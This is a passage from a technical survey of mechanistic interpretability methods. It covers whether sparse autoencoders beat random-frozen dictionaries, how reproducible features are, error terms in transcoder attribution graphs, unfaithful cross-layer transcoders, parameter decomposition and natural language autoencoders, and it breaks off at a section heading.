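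### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

With real models, nobody can check the features directly, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose learning was restricted. One version kept the decoder's directions at their random starting values and trained the rest. A second, the "soft-frozen" version, let each decoder direction move only as far as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more. A third froze the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each entry becomes active.

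They trained these on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, and tested them on explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. They measured interpretability by how well automatically written descriptions of the entries predict which new texts activate them. For sparse probing, they picked the entry most closely related to a concept, such as a profession or a news topic, and measured how well it detected that concept. For causal editing, they swapped the strengths of selected entries between two inputs, to make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak.

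The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 on interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The table lists the other results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama.

| Version | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
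| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' own statistical tests, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the random versions in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The paper's claim that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong. Still, a dictionary with random directions can come close, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence of learned features.

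The soft-frozen version isn't fully random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to another direction that training selects. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an entry has practically no chance of closely matching a given feature, but this doesn't rule out a partial match. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces the possible match to about 0.3, explained variance fell to 0.69. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so partial matches probably don't account for most of the result.

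The editing scores for Llama are hard to interpret for another reason. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. One frozen JumpReLU dictionary explained none of the variance in Llama's activations and was at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, close to the fully trained JumpReLU SAE's 0.527. The Gemma scores are more informative because the trained SAE scores well above 0.5, and only the soft-frozen version matches it.

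A different control randomises the language model but still trains the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on the activations of random transformers often had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. This may be because information in the text survives random layers, as it did for the probes that worked on random copies of BERT.

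Korznikov and colleagues say their findings criticize the tests, not SAEs in general. They ask anyone who proposes a new design to train the frozen versions alongside it and report the gap between them on every test. They have not tried the controls on transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input.

### Whether the same features return

If an SAE finds features that belong to the model, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million, using four SAE designs and three language models. By the usual measures, the additional data often made little difference. For one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the loss recovered was 99.3% with 5 million tokens and 99.5% with 500 million. Probing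 results were also close, and on several other tests the SAEs trained on less data sometimes did better.

The dictionaries were much less alike. Ghosh and colleagues paired the entries of two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities were above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, 2% of entries were shared between the 5-million-token and 500-million-token runs. When the 25-million-token and 50-million-token runs were compared with the same 500-million-token run, the figures were 17% and 29%. For the original ReLU design, the corresponding figures were 28%, 41% and 47%.

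Weakly matched entries could have quite different meanings. In one pair, the entry from the smaller run responded to the word "average" and the text around it, while the other responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the amount of data, because the main results don't include two separate runs on the full 500 million tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers repeat a training run with a new random seed. If that figure applied here, an overlap of 29% would be about as high as one could expect. The overlap might also be inflated, because the runs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the entry has the same index number in both dictionaries,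 which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed.

The share of features that recur in a second run depends heavily on the size of the dictionary and on what counts as a match. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of entries had a match when the dictionary had 512 entries, but only 55% did when it had 32,768.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with different starting weights, to study the question for individual entries. They counted an entry as stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares designs with similar numbers of active entries.

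| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.88 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 9.8% |

Someone choosing a design by explained variance would pick one of the two least reproducible. More training does not fully solve this. For TopK, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

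The unstable entries had little influence on the rebuilt activations or the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often, and this still did much less damage than removing the stable ones. The unstable entries also tended to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

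As a group, the unstable entries in one run spanned much the same region of the activation space as those in another, so they are not simply noise. A simulation suggests how this can happen. Of 100 true features in a 32-dimensional space, 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 reliably but divided up the plane differently in each run, and an entry for one of those 20 features reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. For such features, a claim about the whole region may be reproducible even if a claim about a single entry isn't.

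Reproducibility doesn't show that the features are correct, because a stable entry could be either a feature of the model or an error that the training objective always produces. In the example with e₁ and e₂, an SAE restricted to one direction would learn the mixed one in every successful run. TopK recovered the most features in the simulations by Korznikov and colleagues, but it is among the least stable designs on GPT-2.

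### Tests that detect learning

Reproducibility does seem to indicate whether the model has learned anything. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the entries could still get high interpretability scores.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched entries in SAEs trained from different seeds have similar effects on the output of image models. Li removed one entry's contribution from a layer, separately removed its partner's contribution, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512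 pairs with the most similar directions still failed, which can happen if two entries point the same way but are active on different parts of an image.

When the second SAE had a decoder frozen at random directions, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. This control was almost certain to fail, because a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular learned direction. The SAEs with frozen random decoders also rebuilt activations less well and used more entries.

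A better control used SAEs that were free to learn but were trained on artificial activations with the same variances and correlations as the real ones and no other structure. Only one of the 5,120 pairs passed. The recurring entries must therefore reflect something in the real activations beyond their variances and correlations.

Chanin examined the standard tests in SAEBench, a widely used collection. Two of them involve ablating dictionary entries, one to remove a bias from a classifier and the other to disrupt its recognition of one class. Scores on both could get worse as an SAE trained longer. In a simulation with known features, a perfect dictionary scored lower on the bias test than 11 of 35 trained ones. Similar scores on these two tests, which Ghosh and colleagues used, are therefore poor evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

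The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets. In the simulation, results on ordinary sparse probing rose as SAEs recovered the true features better, but the test became too easy. Using 16 entries, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between entries and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

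Some researchers are instead changing how SAEs are trained. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes an SAE whose entries can have negative as well as positive strengths, and adds a penalty meant to make repeated runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from several runs and built new SAEs from the ones most likely to recur. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs and contained far fewer unstable entries. But a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), still describes a dictionary's directions as candidates that can be identified with the model's features only under further conditions.

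### What the unexplained remainder can contain

Explained variance measures the size of the remainder, h − ĥ, but not its content. In the two-feature example, the remainder carries information and would be wrongly treated as noise. The mixed direction leaves ½(e₁ − e₂) when only the first feature is present and −½(e₁ − e₂) when only the second is. Everything the SAE loses lies on one line, and the sign shows which feature was active.

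The simulations by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that rare features are the most likely to be missing, which matters for anyone who uses an SAE to look for unusual behaviour. A feature active in one text in 100,000 could be absent from the dictionary with hardly any effect on explained variance or average loss recovered, even if the model depends on it in those texts.

SAE developers already make some use of the remainder. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, followed a common practice of training entries that had stopped being active to rebuild what the active entries missed. In their simulation with 20 features in a plane, a diagnostic based on the remainder also recovered some of the true features that individual entries had blurred together.

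In a real language model, the loss recovered measures how much the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild affects predictions in total, for the texts tested. It cannot show whether that effect comes from many small errors or from a few missing features.

### Useful without being true

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a dictionary can be useful even if it doesn't contain the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues consider a version of this argument, that groups of entries capture something meaningful although single entries don't. They object that people label and edit entries one at a time. They also gave the probes five entries instead of one, and the probes were still only about 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate with the trained SAEs than with the best random version.

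The defence is reasonable if someone names a task and shows that the dictionary helps with it. They should compare the dictionary with a random one of the same size and sparsity, to show that the learned directions matter, and with the best simple method that uses no dictionary. The comparison should cover several training runs, in case one did well by chance.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tests a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) on matching equivalent terms, for instance between biomedical vocabularies. On the biomedical tests, the SAE beat a random dictionary of equal width by 0.10 to 0.13 on a measure that equals 1 if the right match always ranks first. The random dictionary did worse than the plain activations on every test, so sparsity alone did not produce the benefit. The two dictionaries had about the same number of active entries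 on average, but the random one used its entries much less evenly, which may explain part of the gap.

Chanin cites AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple methods at steering a language model's output. The result is disputed, and *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply whose title says that SAEs can outperform those methods.

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries for controlling one behaviour of an astronomy model. All 15 did better than a random direction, but 13 did worse than a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations in two conditions. Reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would work. Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18 percentage points, so a researcher who trained a single SAE could have concluded either that the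 method worked or that it didn't.

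## Since 2025: replacement models in which an error term makes the sum exact

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation, but not how the model computes the next one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a method for tracing a chain of such computations on a single prompt. The method replaces part of the model with approximations that are easier to interpret, then adds back each approximation's error so that the altered model reproduces the original's output exactly. This match is guaranteed even if the approximations are poor, so evidence about the explanation has to come from the size of the errors and from interventions on the original model.

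### Transcoders

An SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it is hard to trace how a feature before an MLP affects one after it. A transcoder avoids the problem by taking the MLP's place. It reads the MLP's input x and predicts the output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced the training objective in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). The prediction is

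z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training uses the SAE objective, but the target is the MLP's output instead of the input activation. Each feature has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the prediction in proportion to its activation.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. They trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing the outputs of all the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. With the research model's largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because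 it excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, but the replacement model is clearly a rough copy.

### Building an attribution graph

To explain the output on one prompt, the researchers make the copy exact for that prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns (how much each head takes from each position), its normalization scales and its MLP outputs.
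2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions and freeze the attention patterns and scales at their recorded values.
3. At each layer and position, they subtract the prediction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant error term.
4. They calculate how much each active feature, token embedding and error term contributes to every later feature and to the output logits.
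5. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.

The result of the first three steps is called the local replacement model. The only nonlinear steps left in it are the features' activation functions, so a feature's pre-activation, which is its input to that function, is the sum of the contributions from all sources plus constant biases. If source s has activation aₛ and the frozen model connects it to feature t with weight w, it contributes aₛ × w to the pre-activation of t.

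In one of the paper's examples, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph runs from features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote their first letters, to a feature that promotes "DAG". If the "DAG" feature receives 3 from the "D" features, 2.5 from the "A" features, −0.5 from an unrelated feature and 1 from error terms, its pre-activation is exactly 6, the sum of these contributions.

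Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't explain them, a limitation it shares with DePass. Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows features for the earlier "Sally" promoting the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. It probably did so because the word followed "Aunt" the first time. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". The sums in those graphs are still exact, and no error term reflects the omission, because the attention patterns enter the calculation as constants.

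### An identity that any approximation satisfies

The error term makes the sum exact because

MLP(x) = T(x) + [MLP(x) − T(x)]

for any function T. Suppose T always returns zero. The error terms then equal the complete MLP outputs, and the local replacement model still reproduces every activation and logit. Its graph contains only tokens, error terms and logits, so it explains nothing about the MLPs. A transcoder with random weights would pass in the same way, so the match is no evidence that the features are right.

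The match also holds for only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds its graphs in the same way, notes that the error terms are specific to the input. Suppose an MLP returns 5 and the transcoder predicts 4, so the error term is 1. If a change to the prompt raises the MLP's output to 9 and the prediction to 6, adding the old error term gives 7, which is 2 too low.

The share of the graph that passes through error terms is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues give each error term its own node, with outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so users can see where the explanation stops. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could not trace where the refusal came from, and the error nodes made that failure visible to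 anyone reading the graph.

*ADAG* (2026) avoids error nodes by building its graphs only from tokens, logits and the model's own MLP neurons. It leaves the forward computation unchanged and linearises only the backward pass that assigns credit. Using the neurons themselves removes the approximation error of a transcoder, but the linearised credit may not predict what an intervention would do.

### Replacement and graph completeness scores

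Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to summarise the role of error terms. Both start from the absolute sizes of the contributions, rescaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of the rescaled contributions along it.

- The replacement score is the total strength of all paths from the prompt's tokens to the output. The remaining paths begin at error nodes.
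- The graph completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The only path from a token to the output has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, so the replacement score is 0.4. Graph completeness is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature 0.8, its influence on the output, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67. It is higher than the replacement score because it counts all of the output's input from the feature as explained, even though half of the feature's own input comes from an error node.

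On a prompt that the research model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a graph completeness score of 0.80. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78. Because the completeness scores are similar, the gap in replacement scores probably comes mainly from the number of steps in each path. If errors supply 20% of every node's input, 64% remains free of errors after two steps and 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths, with an average of 2.3 steps against 3.7 on one prompt the researchers compared. A shorter explanation therefore gets a better replacement score whether or not the model itself takes so few steps.

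Pruning lowers both scores because the researchers count removed nodes as errors. On another acronym prompt, graph completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A published diagram is usually even simpler, because people group the features by hand and leave out those they find uninteresting. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these final diagrams.

A transcoder with no error on a prompt would score 1 on both measures even if it computed the MLP's output in a different way than the MLP does.

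### Perturbing the original model

To test whether the graphs describe the original model, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, ablated every feature in each graph and measured how later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.72.

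Some of this agreement is probably automatic. The researchers froze attention patterns in these experiments too, so a feature's output reaches the next feature through nearly fixed linear weights. If the graph shows feature A exciting feature B and B exciting C, suppressing A will lower B almost regardless of how the model works. Ameisen and colleagues say this effect comes "for free", and that the real test is whether C and the output then change as predicted.

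A stricter test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compare the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew from layer to layer after that. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but predicted the direction of the changes slightly worse and their size considerably worse.

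The paper's case studies were more successful, but their tests were coarser. The researchers usually changed several features at once, often set them to negative multiples of their normal values, and chose the layer at which the effect was largest. For example, when they inverted the features for a number ending in 6 in "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the units digit changed, as the graph implied. Adding 9 to itself would explain the 8, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for the 9 are inverted, and the model answered 91. The experiment supports the claim that the model handles magnitude and final digit separately, but not a detailed account of the arithmetic.

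### DifFRACT and the two kinds of accuracy

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) measures both how well the sums hold and how well the graphs predict the effects of ablations. The researchers studied FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. It processes the prompt's words and the image's patches in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of 16 layers. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one target feature at one position and one step.

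Without error terms, replacing all 32 MLPs gave final images whose internal representations had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. When one step was replaced at a time, with error terms and frozen attention, the average was between 0.985 and 1.00, and only rounding kept it below 1.

For a target with pre-activation h, the identity is

h − b = sum of the contributions from features, error terms and inputs,

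where b collects the constants, such as biases. In practice the sum was off by a median of 6.5% for 51 image targets and 4.2% for 35 text targets. The cause was that the program discarded contributions smaller than 0.001, and there were a great many of them. When the researchers recalculated four graphs with more precise arithmetic, the gap changed by at most 0.35 percentage points. The gap therefore measured how much the program had left out.

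| Measure | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap in the sum | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Median gap after pruning | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Average share carried by features | 46% | 84% |
| Average share carried by error terms | 30% | 3.5% |
| Median rank correlation with ablations | 0.69 | 0.56 |

For an image target, the features carried less than half of h − b, even though the sum was within 7%. A user who knew only the 7% figure might think that the graph explained nearly everything. The error terms in the table include features that the program found but had no budget to trace further, as well as the transcoders' own errors. Most of the rest came directly from the model's inputs or was lost to thresholds and pruning.

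For the ablations, Mazur and colleagues removed each graph's 30 most influential features from the original generator, one at a time. After each removal they recorded how the other 29 features changed, which gave 870 pairs per graph, and compared the changes with the graph's predictions.

Running the same ablations inside the local replacement model would have shown nothing about the generator. The graph records how the replacement model adds up its numbers. If a source contributes 2 out of a total of 10 in the graph, deleting it from the replacement model leaves 8 by arithmetic, as long as the same features stay active. In the original generator, the MLPs in between can respond in ways the transcoders do not reproduce, and the quantities that the replacement model treats as fixed errors can change.

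The text graphs had smaller gaps and left much less to error terms than the image graphs, yet they ranked the effects of ablations less accurately. The difference in ranking lies mostly in the weaker effects. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which depends more on the largest effects, was about the same, at 0.76 for text and 0.78 for images. The targets came from the paper's case studies and aren't a random sample. Still, the results show that a graph with smaller gaps and less left to error terms doesn't necessarily predict the effects of ablations better.

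Results from two other image generators support this. The median gap was 20% with FLUX.1 dev and 43% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but the rank correlations were 0.64 and 0.57. Much of the increase in the gap arises because it is measured relative to the target feature's pre-activation, which was smaller in these models. The typical amount missing, before that division, was slightly smaller on FLUX.1 dev than on the first generator.

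Mazur and colleagues also tested whether the graphs were useful for a task. FLUX.1 schnell tends to draw some objects in their usual colour even if the prompt asks for another, so "a white stop sign" often comes out red. Over eight such prompts, the model used the requested colour 36% of the time. Suppressing a feature for red along with three features from its graph raised this to 82%. A simpler method, which picked three features that tended to be active at the same time as the one for red, reached 77%, which was not significantly different. Using the graph ruined the object less often, in 14% of images compared with 22%.

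### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can match a layer's outputs by a different method. The note describes its results as very preliminary. The layer in the example takes the absolute value of each input, using two neurons:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then replaced about 5% of the training data with a single point p, which has 1 in its first three entries and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now also learned a feature of the form

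p × ReLU(λ p·x − c),

which is active on p and outputs p. The layer itself doesn't treat p specially, so the transcoder had memorized something that the model had not.

The sparsity penalty is the reason. Handling p correctly one entry at a time takes three active features, but the memorized feature does it alone. In Olah's experiments, the memorized feature appeared only when the point recurred in the training data and the training rewarded sparsity.

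The memorized feature gives the right output for p but misrepresents which inputs each output depends on. If λ = 1, c = 2 and no other feature is active near p, the feature's activation at p is 3 − 2 = 1, so the first three outputs are correctly 1. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the layer's outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but the feature's activation falls to 0.9, so the transcoder returns 0.9 for all three. A graph built on the transcoder would show each output depending on all three inputs, when in the layer each depends on one.

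Olah argues that replacing a model one layer at a time limits such errors. Two sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list by different steps, but if their memory contents also had to match after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. Each ordinary transcoder likewise has to reproduce the true output of its layer using a single nonlinear step. The absolute-value example shows that the mechanism within that step can still be wrong.

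The proposed remedy is to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. At p, the true Jacobian has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, while the memorized feature adds entries that link the first three inputs to one another's outputs. Olah therefore added a penalty on

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖².

Calculating this directly for a large model would take a lot of compute, but comparing the two Jacobians' effects on random vectors gives the same result on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorized feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly inaccurate.

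A transcoder could reduce this penalty in an unintended way. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can be barely active, so it contributes a lot to the Jacobian but adds little to the sparsity penalty. Olah suggests further penalties that might prevent this. A perfect match between the Jacobians may not be desirable. If a model spreads each feature over several neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains interference that an explanation should leave out.

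Later measurements suggest that the problem also occurs outside toy models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared the Jacobians of six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with those of the MLPs they replace. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity with the true Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a description based on the MLP's own neurons. Features that corresponded to single neurons accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' similarity.

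*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a testbed in which the true features are known. A transcoder had a normalised error of only 0.01, but its output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, so it recovered the features much less well than its error suggested. An SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.47.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

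Olah's argument about sorting applies less well to cross-layer transcoders. They also have to reproduce every layer's output, but an early feature can write directly to a later layer's output, skipping the steps in between.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the consequence in a model whose mechanism the researchers built by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

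(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which detect the two differences. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both differences are present.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without any second-layer features, using eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The resulting graph has separate one-step routes from the inputs to the differences and from the inputs to the answer. In the real model, the answer depends on the differences, and cutting the connection between the layers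 destroys the answer. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, recovered the two steps.

The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because, once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The researchers proposed penalising each layer's vector separately. Someone who had tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how the active features were distributed across layers.

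The evidence from language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the credit in cross-layer graphs went to features in the first two layers, while in graphs from ordinary transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

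The two tools also produced conflicting explanations of how Gemma continues the text of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the cross-layer graph, the model seems to look up a memorized phrase. In the ordinary graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs contribute much of the prediction, and memorization adds to it. Suppressing those verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This suggests that the model uses these features, but the researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer transcoder. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism, so the ordinary transcoders could be the ones showing steps that the model does not take.

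Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related problem. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph merges these repeated steps, so it does not show this. Ameisen and colleagues consider the merging mostly an advantage because it makes graphs easier to read. It is harmless if later layers only amplify the same feature, but misleading if a later layer turns one feature into another.

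In the discussion of these findings, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for a test with inputs other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that two circuits could agree on every input and still work differently, as different methods of multiplication do. The reader's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but changing the model's behaviour also requires knowing about the intermediate steps. The toy model's cross-layer graph leads to a wrong prediction of what happens when one of those steps is blocked.

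Researchers can also check the method against a mechanism that others have already worked out. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11, using MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire built a graph for this prompt. Their cross-layer replacement model matched GPT-2's tokens 59% of the time. The graph contained relevant features, including some that respond to larger numbers in a sequence. But the most influential one promoted roughly the same years whatever the starting year, so it favoured 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. The neurons found earlier do adjust to the starting year. The researchers examined each feature alone, and they suggest that the features may make the right comparison only in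 combination.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Another group of methods divides the model's weights into components instead of approximating its layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for simple components that sum to the original weights, with as few as possible used on any one input. The paper calls the sum requirement "faithfulness", but it barely constrains the individual components, because adding any matrix to one component and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged.

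The other requirements rule out such decompositions. According to Goodfire, components that the method marks as unnecessary on an input must be removable in any combination without harming the output. If someone adds two useless components to a valid decomposition, a matrix M and its negative −M, the sum remains correct, and removing both has no effect. But removing only one changes the weights by M, which will usually damage the output, so the pair fails the test.

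*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a recent version to a language model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each the product of a column vector and a row vector. According to *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, this sum also includes an error term, a residual component called Delta, which contains whatever the rank-one matrices leave out.

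Adversarial parameter decomposition gets its name from adversarial ablations, a search for combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal does damage. The post announcing the work, *interpreting language model parameters*, reports that these ablations seemed important for finding which parts cause the output. The researchers think this casts some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods.

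The components are pieces of the model's own weights, so deleting or changing one changes the original model rather than a replacement model. Goodfire reports using the components to edit the language model's behaviour without further training. A successful edit is evidence that a component has the effect its description implies, at least on the prompts tested.

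## 2026: verbal descriptions scored by how well they rebuild an activation

People have to work out what each feature of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder stands for. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a tool that instead describes activations in English. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores. A high score shows that the description carries information about the activation, but later studies have found high-scoring descriptions in which most of the checkable claims are false.

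### Training the two models

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the tool a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Both of its parts start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation h in place of one token's vector, and writes a text z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer h came from. It reads z and returns an estimate ĥ(z). Training tries to minimise the average of

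‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

after rescaling every activation to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To keep the text in English, they rely on an initial supervised stage and a penalty during the reinforcement learning that follows. In the supervised stage, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. Claude never saw the activations, so the lists are guesses based on the snippets. This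 stage alone gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the supervised stage.

In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs ended in garbled text even though explained variance went up. With both safeguards, the NLAs for three Claude models still produced readable text and reached an explained variance of 0.6 to 0.8.

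Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, explains why the researchers test a description by rebuilding the activation from it. They can't check the description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes. As with sparse autoencoders, developers train the tool to improve the same quantity they then report.

### False details

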